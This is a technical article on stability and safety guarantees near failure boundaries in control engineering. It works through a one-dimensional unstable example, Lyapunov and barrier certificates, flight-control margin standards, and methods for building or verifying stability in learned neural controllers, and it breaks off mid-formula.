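# Stability Requirements Near Failure Boundaries and Whether Learned Agents Can Meet Them

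## What control engineers require near a failure boundary

Control engineering is the design of systems that measure their own behaviour and correct it, such as an autopilot that holds an aircraft's altitude or a governor that holds a turbine's speed. Engineers call a system safety-critical if a fault in it can kill people or destroy equipment. Such a system must stay within known bounds even when something pushes it close to failing, and its designers must prove that it will before anyone uses it. The failure boundary is the edge of the set of states that count as failure, such as a stall, a collision or an irreversible deletion.

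Engineers developed these requirements for controllers simple enough to write out on a page. An agent that learns its behaviour from data may contain millions of adjustable numbers that no engineer chose, and researchers disagree about what could make such an agent safe to rely on near the boundary. Some build a guarantee into the learned controller, while others leave the controller unchanged and add a separate protective layer that provides the guarantee. Advocates of active inference, a theory and design method in which an agent perceives and acts by minimising a quantity called free energy, argue that the minimisation itself keeps the agent within bounds. Sceptics reply that any guarantee is only as good as the model it relies on. Judging between these views requires knowing exactly what engineers ask for, which is easier to see in a system small enough to work out by hand.

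### A small unstable system

Take a system whose condition at any moment is a single number x, its state. It could be the lean of a balancing robot, or the pitch of an aircraft that does not right itself. The state changes according to a rule, the dynamics:

dx/dt = x + u + w

Time is in seconds. The control u is the push from a motor or rudder, limited to |u| ≤ 1. The disturbance w represents gusts, bumps and other uncommanded inputs, with |w| ≤ 0.2. The system fails at |x| = 2, so the safe set (the states that do not count as failure) is |x| < 2. Without control, the first term on the right makes any deviation grow, and x doubles about every 0.7 seconds.

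Feedback means choosing the control from the measured state. A simple choice is u = −3x, a push three times the size of the deviation and against it. The dynamics become dx/dt = −2x + w, and the solutions obey

|x(t)| ≤ e^(−2t)·|x(0)| + 0.1

The first term dies away. What remains is the ultimate bound, 0.2/2 = 0.1, a twentieth of the distance to failure.

The formula −3x reaches the motor's full strength at |x| = 1/3. Beyond that point the control saturates, staying at size 1 however far x moves, and for positive x the dynamics become dx/dt = x − 1 + w. The bound above therefore does not apply in five sixths of the safe set.

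### What stability promises

Aleksandr Lyapunov, a Russian mathematician, gave the basic definitions in 1892. An equilibrium is a state at which the undisturbed system stays put, here x = 0. It is stable if for every distance ε > 0 there is a starting distance δ > 0 such that

|x(0)| < δ implies |x(t)| < ε for all t ≥ 0

The equilibrium x = 0 is asymptotically stable if it is stable and x(t) tends to 0 from every starting point close enough to 0. The region of attraction is the set of all starting points from which x(t) tends to 0. For u = −3x with the motor limit and no disturbance, that region is |x| < 1, because when |x| > 1 the term x outweighs the motor's strongest push.

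Lyapunov also found a way to prove stability without solving the equation. Write the dynamics as dx/dt = f(x), and look for a function V that is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and falling along every path:

dV/dt = ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 for x ≠ 0

Such a V is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that decreases as the system runs. In the example, V = x² works. Its rate of change is −4x² while the control is linear and −2|x|(1 − |x|) once the motor saturates, so V decreases when 0 < |x| < 1, but not at or beyond |x| = 1. An engineer can check an inequality of this kind even for a realistic aircraft model, whose solutions nobody can write down. V is therefore a certificate, meaning a function or bound that proves a stability or safety property and that others can check.

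Neither definition has a place for the disturbance. Bounded-input bounded-output stability supplies one: every bounded input must produce a bounded output. For a linear system that starts at rest, let h(t) be its response to a single sharp kick. The property holds exactly when the integral of |h(t)| over all time is finite, and then

sup |x| ≤ (∫ |h(t)| dt) · sup |w|

where sup is the largest size that a signal ever reaches. With u = −3x and no saturation, h(t) = e^(−2t), the integral is 1/2, and the bound comes out at 0.1 again. But this version assumes a start at rest, and it covers only the output that the engineer chose to watch. Something else inside the system may be growing.

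Input-to-state stability, which the mathematician Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1989, covers the start and the whole state together. A system has the property if there are functions β and γ such that, for every start and every bounded disturbance,

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(sup |w|)

The function β grows with the size of the initial state and shrinks to zero with time, while γ is zero at zero and strictly increasing. In *Input-to-state stability meets small-gain theory* (2024), β describes the transient and γ the lasting deviation. A bounded disturbance therefore leaves the state in a set whose size depends on the disturbance bound. *Input-to-state Stable Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with Realtime Feasibility* (2026) applies this result to controllers that plan ahead. For systems that move in discrete steps, as digital controllers do, *Ellipsoidal constrained state estimation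 in presence of bounded disturbances* (2020) uses the same inequality with a step counter in place of t. *Stability and stabilization* gives an equivalent test, which requires that the undisturbed system be stable and that every path tend to a ball whose radius is set by the size of the input.

For the linear version of the example, β(r, t) = r·e^(−2t) and γ(s) = s/2. The version with a real motor does not have the property, and no controller with |u| ≤ 1 can provide it, because a state that starts beyond |x| = 1 runs away even without a disturbance. Engineers then settle for a local version of the property, which restricts the initial states and the disturbances. With u = −3x, γ(s) = s/2 still holds for steady disturbances up to 2/3. A stronger steady disturbance pushes the state from rest past |x| = 1/3, where the motor saturates, and the state then continues to move away until the system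 fails.

These properties all concern an operating point, and none of them alone determines where failure lies. If the weaker feedback u = −1.05x replaces u = −3x, the linear equation becomes dx/dt = −0.05x + w, which is still asymptotically stable, bounded-input bounded-output stable and input-to-state stable. But its ultimate bound is 0.2/0.05 = 4, twice the distance to failure. With the motor limit restored, a steady push of 0.2 takes the state from rest to |x| = 2 in about 7.5 seconds.

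Flight control engineers usually check an aircraft's stability using linear approximations, one for each flight condition. But a nonlinear aircraft can be unstable at a condition where the linear check passes. According to *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets* (2026), this becomes more likely as the aerodynamics become more nonlinear, for instance in hypersonic flight.

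### Staying inside a set

Forward invariance is the property that bears on failure. A set is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves. *V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025), a paper on learning safety conditions from recorded data, defines a system as safe under a control policy if some set of safe states is forward invariant under that policy. This definition does not require convergence, so the state may keep moving inside the set indefinitely.

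The Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo found the test in 1942. Describe the set by a smooth function h that is positive inside, zero at the edge and negative outside, with a gradient that does not vanish at the edge. If the dynamics dx/dt = f(x) have unique solutions, the set is forward invariant exactly when

∇h(x)·f(x) ≥ 0 wherever h(x) = 0

The inequality means that the motion at every point on the edge must be inwards or along the edge. Interior points need no checking, because a continuous path cannot leave without crossing the edge. For a system with control u and disturbance w, each edge point must have an available u that satisfies the inequality for every possible w.

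We can apply this to the interval |x| ≤ c. At x = c, the strongest control gives dx/dt = c − 1 + w. In the worst case w = 0.2, so x stays still or moves inwards only if c ≤ 0.8. The safe set has its edge at x = 2, where even the strongest control leaves an outward speed between 0.8 and 1.2. So no controller, learned or otherwise, can make the safe set forward invariant. A controller can at best keep the system in a smaller set within it.

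A barrier certificate uses Nagumo's condition to prove that a particular controller keeps the system out of failure. It is a function B that is at least zero at every permitted start and negative at every failure state. Wherever B = 0, its gradient must be nonzero, as before, and its rate of change along the controlled system's paths must be at least zero. For the saturating controller u = −3x and starts within |x| ≤ 0.5, the function B = 0.64 − x² is a barrier certificate. It is zero at |x| = 0.8, where the worst disturbance just cancels the motor's net push.

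Nagumo's condition is silent until the state touches the edge, which makes it awkward as a rule for choosing actions. A controller that obeyed it and nothing more could race outwards and reverse at the last instant. A control barrier function spreads the restriction over the interior. In the definition that Tayal and colleagues take from Aaron Ames and co-workers, the dynamics have the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, the function B is positive inside the set and zero at its edge, and every state must satisfy

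max over available u of [ ∇B(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + κ(B(x)) ] ≥ 0

where κ is a strictly increasing function with κ(0) = 0. Any sufficiently smooth control law that keeps the bracket at or above zero keeps the system in the set. Far inside, κ(B) is large and B may fall quickly. Near the edge κ(B) shrinks, and at the edge itself the inequality turns into Nagumo's.

In the example, B = 0.64 − x², κ(B) = B, and the inequality must hold for the worst disturbance. The control u can be anywhere from −1 to 0 at x = 0.4, must be below about −0.79 at x = 0.7, and must be −1 (full reverse) at x = 0.8. The condition limits the allowed values of u but leaves the choice among them to the controller, so an engineer can apply it to any kind of controller. Safety filters, which pass safe actions and replace unsafe ones, often work this way.

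### Lost before it fails

The recoverable set contains the states from which the available control can still avoid failure for ever. In the example, it is |x| ≤ 0.8 against the worst disturbance and |x| ≤ 1 with no disturbance. States between these limits and |x| = 2 are still in the safe set, so an observer who looks only for failure would find nothing wrong. But from x = 1.1, failure is unavoidable even with the motor at full strength and no disturbance. The distance beyond 1 grows as 0.1·e^t and reaches 1 after ln 10, or about 2.3 seconds, which puts x at the failure boundary of 2.

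| Start, motor at full reverse | No disturbance | Worst disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0.5 | recovers | recovers |
| x = 0.9 | recovers | fails after 2.5 s |
| x = 1.1 | fails after 2.3 s | fails after 1.4 s |
| x = 1.5 | fails after 0.7 s | fails after 0.5 s |

An engineer who overlooks this can choose a barrier function that looks right but does not keep the system safe. The natural first attempt is B = 4 − x², which is positive on the safe set and zero at failure. With κ(B) = B, the inequality still has a solution at |x| = 1.4. It has none from about |x| = 1.45, by which point even the most helpful disturbance in the stated range could not save the system. Tayal and colleagues mention the general difficulty that, under control bounds, the optimisation that picks a safe action can have no feasible solution.

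Reachability analysis avoids the guess by computing the recoverable set. Let ℓ(x) be a function that is negative exactly on the failure states, for example ℓ(x) = 2 − |x|. In steps of time, and leaving out the disturbance, the value of a state is

B(x_t) = min { ℓ(x_t), max over u of B(x_(t+1)) }

Under this recursion, a state has a non-negative value if it is not itself a failure and some control leads to another state with a non-negative value. The recoverable set is where B ≥ 0. Protecting against disturbances also requires taking a minimum over w inside the maximum over u. The computation is trivial in one dimension, but the number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Tayal and colleagues give this as a reason to learn the function from data. A learned B estimates the recoverable set, and an error near the set's edge matters far more than the same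 error in the middle.

### Margins, and the standards that set them

Engineers never have the exact dynamics, so they also ask how wrong the model may be before the loop goes unstable. They usually answer with two stability margins, one for gain and one for phase. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) defines both carefully. The gain margin is the range of factors g_L < g < g_U, around g = 1, by which the loop's strength can be multiplied while the closed loop stays stable. The phase margin is the largest angle φ by which every oscillation going round the loop may lag or lead without causing instability. A delay of τ seconds makes an oscillation of frequency ω (in radians per second) lag by the angle ωτ. Engineers quote gain in decibels, 20·log₁₀(g), so ±6 dB means roughly doubling or halving the loop's strength.

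With u = −3x and no saturation, multiplying the gain by g turns the example into dx/dt = (1 − 3g)x, which is stable for every g above 1/3. The lower gain margin is 1/3, or −9.5 dB. There is no upper gain margin, though a real motor with lag would have one. The phase margin is about 70°, enough to tolerate a delay of about 0.44 seconds.

These figures are good, and they are the same whether failure lies at 2 or at 0.05. Their one connection to the recoverable set is through saturation. A saturated motor with output 1 at state x acts like a linear controller of gain 1/|x|, which is 1/(3|x|) of the design gain. As the state moves out, this fraction falls and the remaining gain margin shrinks. At |x| = 1 the fraction is 1/3 and no margin is left.

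The classic source of stability margins for military aircraft is MIL-F-9490D, the US Air Force's 1975 specification for flight control systems. Its margins depend on airspeed and the frequency of the motion. An aeroelastic mode is a characteristic vibration in which the structure bends and the airflow responds.

| Frequency of the motion | Operational speed range | At the limit airspeed |
|---|---|---|
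| Below 0.06 Hz | ±4.5 dB, ±30° | ±3 dB, ±20° |
| 0.06 Hz up to the first aeroelastic mode | ±6 dB, ±45° | ±4.5 dB, ±30° |
| Above the first aeroelastic mode | ±8 dB, ±60° | ±6 dB, ±45° |

The margins have to hold with the worst centre of gravity, mass distribution and external load. They cover both increases and decreases in gain because, on an airframe that is unstable without feedback, too little gain can be as dangerous as too much, as in the example. They are larger at high frequencies because models are less accurate there. The values in the specification came from earlier successful aircraft and were regarded as minimums for largely trouble-free service.

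The table requires less stability margin at the limit airspeed than in ordinary flight, and at 15 percent above that airspeed it requires only that the loop be stable at its nominal gain and phase. The reasoning was that reduced stability is acceptable outside the operational envelope, where the aircraft should seldom be. Other clauses in the specification do more than these margins to protect an aircraft close to failure. No failure or combination of failures, unless extremely remote, may take the aircraft out of its permissible flight envelope or leave it unable to return to its service envelope. In effect, the aircraft must stay in the recoverable set. Compliance analyses must include major nonlinearities such as limits on actuator speed. The specification defines gusts by their probability of exceedance and sets no hard ceiling, so the fixed bound |w| ≤ 0.2 in the example is an idealisation.

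The US Department of Defense's *Flight Control Systems* (2008), or MIL-DTL-9490E, superseded the 1975 text. It became inactive for new designs on the same day, and for those it refers engineers to an industry standard, SAE International's *Aerospace – Flight Control Systems* (AS94900), which also has a table of gain and phase margin requirements. The August 2018 revision, SAE International's *AS94900A Vehicle Management Systems*, applies the standard to the flight control functions of a wider vehicle management system. In civil aviation, Federal Aviation Administration regulations also include gain and phase margins, as Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler note in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (2024).

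Rocket engineers use similar figures, with some flexibility. NASA's August 2022 bulletin, *Launch Vehicle Flight Control Stability Margin Reduction Considerations*, gives targets for the rigid vehicle of 6 dB and 30° at nominal parameter values, and 3 dB and 20° when analysts vary the parameters. If a design falls short, engineers need to study the physics behind the shortfall, run sensitivity studies, simulate what the instability would do, and compare the design with alternatives. NASA's engineers may accept lower margins after successful flights and tests of the model.

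A loop can meet these gain and phase margin requirements and still be fragile. Seiler and colleagues construct one with a phase margin of 45° and gain margins from 0.2 to 2.1, enough for the ±6 dB and ±45° in the middle row above, but a small simultaneous change in gain and phase destabilises it. Engineers who designed by hand rarely produced such loops, since their controllers had too few free parameters. Automatic optimisation over a rich class of controllers can improve both margins while making the loop less robust to combined changes, which is a concern for anyone who trains a controller.

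The remedy is the disk margin. In its balanced form it is the largest α for which the loop tolerates every complex factor

f = (1 + δ/2) / (1 − δ/2), with |δ| < α

so that gain and phase vary at once. The example with u = −3x has α = 1, which covers gain factors between 1/3 and 3 and phase shifts up to 53°. The phase figure is lower than the 70° above because a disk has to leave room for combinations.

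A control barrier function that enforces a protective limit through feedback changes the loop gain when it becomes active near that limit, so the margins computed for ordinary flight no longer apply. *Robust Linear Design for Flight Control Systems with Operational Constraints* (2025) computes gain and phase margins for every on-off combination of the constraints. The method treats each combination as fixed, so the margins don't account for switching between them.

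### What "by construction" means

Four kinds of evidence can stand behind a claim that a controller stays within bounds, and people often run them together.

Testing is the weakest and most common form of evidence. Engineers run the controller many times in simulation under random conditions, then on the real machine, and count failures. If a thousand independent runs produce no failures, engineers can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent, but only for conditions like those tested. This restriction is a particular problem near the failure boundary, because a good controller seldom brings the system there.

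Verification after training is stronger. An engineer freezes the controller and searches for a certificate, such as a Lyapunov function or a barrier certificate. If the search succeeds, the proof covers every state in its scope, including states that no test visited. The search may fail even if the controller is safe, and any further training voids the proof.

When a guarantee is enforced from outside the learned part, that part can propose any action. A separate component with its own proof, such as a safety filter, determines the final action. The guarantee then depends on that component and the model inside it.

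A guarantee by construction holds for every setting of the learned parameters, because of how the agent is built. The example allows a very short one. Let a neural network with a smooth output n(x) choose the gain, and set

u = −k(x)·x, cut off at ±1, with k(x) = 1.25 + e^(n(x))

The exponential is positive, so the gain always exceeds 1.25, and at |x| = 0.8 the control opposes the deviation at full strength. By Nagumo's condition, the interval |x| ≤ 0.8 is forward invariant for any network weights, before, during and after training, so training affects only how the system behaves inside the interval.

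The phrase "for every setting" covers only the parameters. If the true disturbance reaches 0.25, the system can move outwards from |x| = 0.8 even at full control, and failure can follow in about 3.2 seconds. The guarantee has no safety margin there because the interval was already the largest possible. A designer could add a margin by keeping the system in a smaller interval, but this would leave somewhat less freedom of action.

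Real designs follow the same pattern. In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026), a network flies a simulated multicopter by picking one of 81 gain settings every tenth of a second. All 81 share a certificate, so every choice is certified. They need a shared certificate because switching between controllers that are each stable alone can destabilise a system. The certificate covers a prescribed set of starting states, and the experiments examine behaviour beyond the nominal model separately. *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025) adds a neural network to a stable base controller in a way that keeps the system stable without constraining the network's parameters, so ordinary training methods apply.

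Junnarkar and colleagues enforce a required disk margin while training a neural controller by reinforcement learning. After each training step, their method checks whether the new controller still has the margin. If the check fails, an optimisation moves the parameters to nearby values for which the margin can be certified. The resulting controllers have a proof as good as any other for the same model, but the parameters straight after a training step may lack one. Unlike a guarantee by construction, this guarantee therefore depends on the checking procedure and would lapse if somebody continued training without it.

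A learned agent is any system that turns observations into actions using parameters fitted to data by optimisation. In reinforcement learning, the data come from the agent's own trials and the optimisation increases a reward. Imitation learning uses recordings of someone else's actions. The parameters are usually the weights of a neural network. The multicopter network, with layers of 96, 256, 256 and 81 units, has about 111,000 of them, none set by hand. Some learned agents have only a policy, a direct rule from observation to action. Others, commonly including active inference agents, also learn a model of how the world responds and use it to choose actions. A language-model agent chooses commands and tool calls by generating text, and it is not obvious what its state x should be.

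## Guarantees carried by the learned controller itself

A network that only chooses the gain in u = −k(x)·x can guarantee stability by construction because the example has one state and a simple, known equation. Aircraft and robots have many states, and their controllers usually also need memory. For these systems, some researchers build stability into the network, while others train a fairly ordinary network and then prove it stable. Neither approach needs a second component to overrule the agent.

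### Correcting a network's predictions

Suppose a neural network f̂(x) predicts how a system's state will move. Nothing prevents it from predicting motion that runs away. Manek and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models*, train a second network V alongside it, which acts as a Lyapunov function, and use V to correct every prediction. They require

∇V(x)·f(x) ≤ −αV(x)

for a chosen α > 0, so that V decays at least exponentially. Let r = ∇V·f̂ + αV be the amount by which the raw prediction breaks this rule. If r ≤ 0, the prediction stands. If r > 0, the fault lies entirely in the component of f̂ along ∇V, the direction in which V climbs fastest. Subtracting λ∇V from f̂ lowers ∇V·f̂ by λ|∇V|², so λ = r/|∇V|² removes exactly the excess. The corrected model is

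f(x) = f̂(x) − ∇V(x)·max(0, r)/|∇V(x)|²

This correction is the smallest that satisfies the rule, because it leaves motion along the level surfaces of V unchanged. It consists of ordinary network operations, so training can adjust f̂ and V together.

The division by |∇V|² would fail wherever V has a flat spot away from the equilibrium. Manek and Kolter therefore build V from an input-convex network, a type whose output is a bowl-shaped function of its input. They subtract the bowl's value at the origin, cut off anything negative and add a small term ε|x|², which puts the lowest point at the equilibrium. Then V(x(t)) ≤ V(x(0))·e^(−αt). Since V lies between ε|x|² and M|x|² for some M,

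|x(t)| ≤ √(M/ε)·|x(0)|·e^(−αt/2)

The bound holds for any finite weights, including random ones before training. On a simulated eight-link pendulum, a plain network's error kept growing over about 1,000 time steps, while the stable model's error fell again towards the end, as the model and the simulated pendulum both came to rest.

All this applies to the model, not to the plant (the system being controlled). Suppose f̂ has learned the example system perfectly with the motor switched off, so that f̂(x) = x. With V = x², the correction turns this into −αx/2, which describes a system that returns to zero, while the real system still moves away from it. Manek and Kolter accordingly limit their claim to cases where the whole dynamics are to be learned, and say that the method does not supply a stabilising controller for a known plant.

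*Data-Driven Control with Inherent Lyapunov Stability* (2023) learns a model, a controller and a Lyapunov function together, and projects the model so that it is exponentially stable under that controller. The theorem proves stability only for the projected model. If the controller does not stabilise the real system, the projected model is stable anyway, and the only sign of the problem may be a poorer fit to the data.

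### Networks with memory that cannot run away

A single measurement rarely reveals a plant's whole state, so controllers often have to remember earlier ones. A network that feeds its own past values back into itself can become unstable without any plant attached. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, describe a class of networks with memory for which this cannot happen. At step t the network receives an input e_t, updates an internal state s_t and computes the outputs z_t of its artificial neurons:

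s_(t+1) = A·s_t + B·z_t + C·e_t + b

z_t = σ(D·z_t + E·s_t + F·e_t + c)

The capital letters are weight matrices, and σ is a fixed function whose slope is always between 0 and 1. Because z_t appears on both sides of the second equation, the network has to solve for it, which is why its name includes "equilibrium".

Every network in the class is contracting. If two copies start from different internal states and receive the same inputs, the gap between them after t steps is at most K·a^t times the initial gap, for some K > 0 and 0 ≤ a < 1, so the effect of the initial state fades over time. The proof applies Lyapunov's method to the gap, showing that a quadratic function of it shrinks at every step if a matrix H, which depends on the weights, is positive definite (the matrix counterpart of a positive number).

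Enforcing that condition during training would be slow for a large network. Revay and colleagues start from an arbitrary matrix X, form H = XᵀX + εI, which is positive definite for any X, and compute the network's weights from the blocks of H. Ordinary training methods can then adjust X without any constraint. The exponential in the earlier gain network similarly kept a single number positive.

A similar construction limits how strongly the output can react to a change in the input, but a tight limit reduces accuracy. On vibration measurements from an F-16 fighter, with networks of about 118,000 parameters, a sensitivity limit of 10 gave a prediction error of 30 percent. A limit of 100, which still provides moderate robustness, gave 17 percent, close to the 16 percent with no limit.

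A contracting network can still be a poor controller. One that always outputs u = 0 is contracting, but with it the example system fails from almost any initial state. Whether the closed loop is stable depends on how the designer connects the network to the plant.

### Learning over all stabilising controllers

Linear control theory offers a safe way to connect a learned component to a controller. In the 1970s Dante Youla, Vladimír Kučera and others found a way to describe every linear controller that stabilises a given linear plant. The designer starts with one stabilising controller and adds a model that predicts the next measurement. The designer then feeds the difference between the measurement and the prediction into a stable system Q, and adds the output of Q to the control signal.

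In the example, leaving the motor limit aside for now, the base controller is −3x and the surprise is the disturbance w, which the controller can compute as dx/dt − x − u. With u = −3x + v and v = Q(w),

dx/dt = −2x + v + w

|x(t)| ≤ e^(−2t)·|x(0)| + (sup |v| + 0.2)/2

A stable Q turns a bounded w into a bounded v, so x stays bounded as well. This holds for every stable Q because the controller's prediction accounts for v, so v doesn't affect the surprises and Q never creates a new feedback loop. For any other stabilising controller, some Q can reproduce its behaviour, because the initial state and the surprises, together with the model, determine the whole history of the state.

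Recurrent equilibrium networks are a natural choice for Q. Revay and colleagues tried one on a small linear plant with the control input limited to |u| ≤ 5. It responded strongly to small disturbances and held back on large ones to stay within the limit. A linear controller responds in proportion to the disturbance, so limiting its response to large disturbances also weakened its response to small ones. In *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System*, Wang, Barbara and colleagues (2021) prove that controllers with such a network as Q can approximate any stabilising nonlinear controller for a linear plant, even when sensors measure only part of the state.

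*Neural System Level Synthesis* (Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate, 2022) uses the control law u = K′(x) + M(w) for nonlinear plants. K′ is a base controller that already stabilises the plant, M is any stable network, and w is the observed state minus the model's prediction. If the model is exact and the full state is measured, the closed loop remains stable for any such M. If K′ is itself a stable map, every stabilising policy can be obtained by choosing a suitable M, though recurrent equilibrium networks may represent only some of these choices.

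In one simulation, twelve vehicles swapped positions. Training covered only the first five seconds, but the stability theorem guarantees that the vehicles settle at their targets however long they run. The vehicles also avoided each other, because the training objective included a penalty that produced this behaviour. The theorem does not guarantee this avoidance, which is the more important requirement for a fleet in which collision is the failure.

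The hardest combination is a nonlinear plant with incomplete measurements. Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *React to Surprises*, assume a base controller that makes the closed loop contracting with bounded gain. They also assume an observer (a running estimate of the state) that is contracting and reproduces the plant exactly when nothing disturbs it. One might expect any contracting Q to keep the closed loop contracting. They give a counterexample with a single state:

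x_(t+1) = 0.5·|x_t| + u_t − η_t + w_t

where η is a known reference signal. Because of the absolute value, the size of a surprise now depends on where the estimate is, and so on the control. A feedback loop forms after all. With a strong enough Q and a constant disturbance of 2, two runs from different starts settle into different motions and never meet.

Both runs stay bounded, however. The observer's error has a bound that depends on the disturbance and not on Q, so the state stays within a tube around its undisturbed path, and the tube's width is proportional to the disturbance. For safety, this boundedness matters more than whether two runs converge. But the theorem guarantees only that a tube exists, so an engineer still has to calculate whether it fits inside the safe set.

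The practical case for building stability into the controller rests largely on what happens during training. Barbara and colleagues trained one controller on a cost function that rewarded low effort and ignored stability. The policy u = 0 minimizes that cost but leaves the loop unstable. Their network reduced the cost and kept the loop stable because it could represent only stabilizing policies. On a classic problem whose optimal controller is close to instability, they also compared their design with an unprotected network that adds its output to the same base controller but acts on raw measurements. The unprotected network passed through unstable policies during training, and some later versions looked stable over the training period but diverged in longer simulations.

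The same paper relaxes the assumption of an exact model. For a cart balancing a pole whose mass could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.35 kg, Barbara and colleagues limited the gain of Q so that the product of the gains around the loop stayed below 1. Their controller remained stable over the whole range and performed close to the best achievable level. A standard recurrent network without the guarantee performed well over most of the range but became unstable at low masses. The guarantee can therefore hold for an inexact model if the error stays within a stated range, but Q must be more constrained.

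Motor limits are a separate difficulty, and they matter most near failure. In the example, we can restore the limit |u| ≤ 1 and have Q multiply the surprise by 10. This Q is stable, so the theorem for the plant without limits applies. It predicts that x will settle at 1.1 under a steady push of 0.2. With the real motor, the control saturates at full reverse when x reaches 1, which is too late to prevent failure. The system goes from rest to failure in about 3.1 seconds.

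Limiting the network's output to |v| ≤ 1.4 fixes this. At x = 0.8 the total command −3x + v is then at most −1, so the motor runs at full reverse, and by Nagumo's condition the interval |x| ≤ 0.8 is forward invariant for every Q. Furieri and colleagues note that their results can extend to local stability. The designer then has to work out the region where stability holds, because the agent's behavior near the failure boundary depends mainly on that region.

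### Training first and proving afterwards

Proving stability after training allows more freedom in the network's form and requires no initial stabilising controller. A learner adjusts a controller and a candidate Lyapunov function V until the decrease condition holds at a finite set of sample states. A verifier then tries to prove the condition throughout a region or find a counterexample, a state that violates it. The learner adds any counterexample to its samples and trains again.

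Chang, Roohi and Gao applied this loop to neural controllers in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019). Their verifier, run repeatedly during training, was an SMT solver, which decides whether any values can satisfy a set of formulas. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024), Yang, Dai and colleagues report that methods using such solvers produced only simple controllers and that the 2019 method had difficulty beyond two state dimensions. The early pendulum demonstrations also allowed a motor torque of up to 8.15 times the gravity torque, and a pendulum with a motor that strong can recover from almost any state.

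Yang and colleagues limited the motor to a third of the gravity torque and changed the loop in two ways. They looked for counterexamples during training with a gradient search, which takes little compute and climbs towards the worst violation but gives no proof. They ran the verifier, which takes far more compute, only on the finished network.

They also changed the statement to be proved. Earlier methods required V to decrease throughout a chosen box of states, including states that no controller could recover. Yang and colleagues require only that every state in the box satisfy one of two conditions:

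- V falls by at least the fraction κ in the next step, and the next state is still in the box.
- V(x) ≥ ρ, which places the state outside the certified region.

In the example, the older requirement fails on the box |x| ≤ 1.5 because V = x² increases at x = 1.2 whatever the controller does. A proof of the newer requirement can succeed with a suitable ρ below 1, which certifies the region |x| < √ρ.

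The verifier, α,β-CROWN, computes linear upper and lower bounds on each layer of the network and carries them through to a bound on the final expression over the whole box. If that bound is too loose to be conclusive, the verifier splits the box into smaller ones and checks each separately. This method, called branch and bound, runs well on graphics processors, but the number of boxes can grow very quickly with the number of state variables. The proof must cover the plant's state and, when measurements are incomplete, the error of the state estimate.

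| System | Dimensions in the proof | Verification time |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, full state measured | 2 | 33 s |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 39 s |
| Pendulum, angle measured | 4 | 94 s |
| Planar quadrotor, full state measured | 6 | 1.1 h |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 8.9 h |

The time increased by a factor of about 340 from four dimensions to eight, but the systems also differ in other ways, so the table does not isolate how time grows with dimension.

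A proof is also only as reliable as the program that checks it. Yang and colleagues found that an earlier verifier had skipped parts of the region it was meant to cover. The corrected version failed on the six-dimensional aircraft model that the original had appeared to certify.

### How far verification has scaled

The largest gains since then have come from training networks that are easy to verify. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, observe that eliminating individual counterexamples does little to tighten the bounds the verifier later computes, so they train on the bounds. They cover the region of interest with boxes, and the learner reduces the worst violation the bounds allow in each box. After each pass, it splits the boxes it cannot yet certify. A separate term in the training objective rewards a large certified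 region, because a network could otherwise satisfy the condition by certifying a very small one.

For the six-dimensional quadrotor, this cut verification time from 1.1 hours to 49 seconds and made the certified region 16 times larger. With incomplete measurements, verification time fell from 8.9 hours to 0.8 hours and the region became 164 times larger. If those factors compare volumes and the regions keep their shape, the first region grew by a factor of about 1.6 in each of six directions, and the second by about 1.9 in each of eight. That is a large improvement, but the starting regions must have been small. The method also assumes that the dynamics are known.

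Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly enlarged regions or relaxed assumptions, while the number of dimensions has grown little:

- *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) uses SMT proofs to certify less conservative regions than standard analytical methods do, and leaves high-dimensional systems to future work.
- *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) tests a ring of linked units at several sizes. Its forward invariant regions are consistently larger than those of a standard linear design, but high-dimensional verification remains, in its words, "an open challenge".
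- *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) certifies a controller for a magnetically levitated iron ball, a system with three states, using a controller learned from data. The region where V actually decreases is larger than the certified one.
- *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) combines the two approaches. The network's structure makes V positive by construction, which leaves fewer conditions to verify, and a further procedure extends the certified region beyond the training domain without retraining.

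Building stability into the controller avoids the search over boxes. The twelve vehicles of Furieri and colleagues have 48 states in total, six times as many as the largest system in the table, and needed no verifier. Furieri and colleagues begin with a stabilising controller and a theorem about the plant, while a verifier has to establish stability from the equations. Their construction is the stronger option for a plant with a good model and a working controller, as most aircraft have. If a new machine has no working controller, verification can supply the first stabilising one, provided the machine has few enough states. Yang and colleagues name controllers that act on camera images as a goal for later work.

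### Barrier functions with proofs

Safety does not require convergence, so a barrier function is enough. But the barrier condition contains the product ∇B(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u), so a verifier has to bound the gradient of one network multiplied by the plant's dynamics. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) propagates linear bounds through the gradient and replaces each product of two bounded quantities with linear bounds, which allows larger networks to be verified than before.

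Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, need no equations for the plant. They observe where it goes in one step from each of many sample states, join the samples into triangles (or their higher-dimensional equivalents), and make the barrier function W linear on each triangle. A network of the common ReLU type also computes a piecewise-linear function, so W is a neural network in another form. Here W ≤ 0 marks the certified set. At every corner x of a triangle, with x⁺ the state one step later, they require

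W(x⁺) − γ·W(x) + b·L·c < 0

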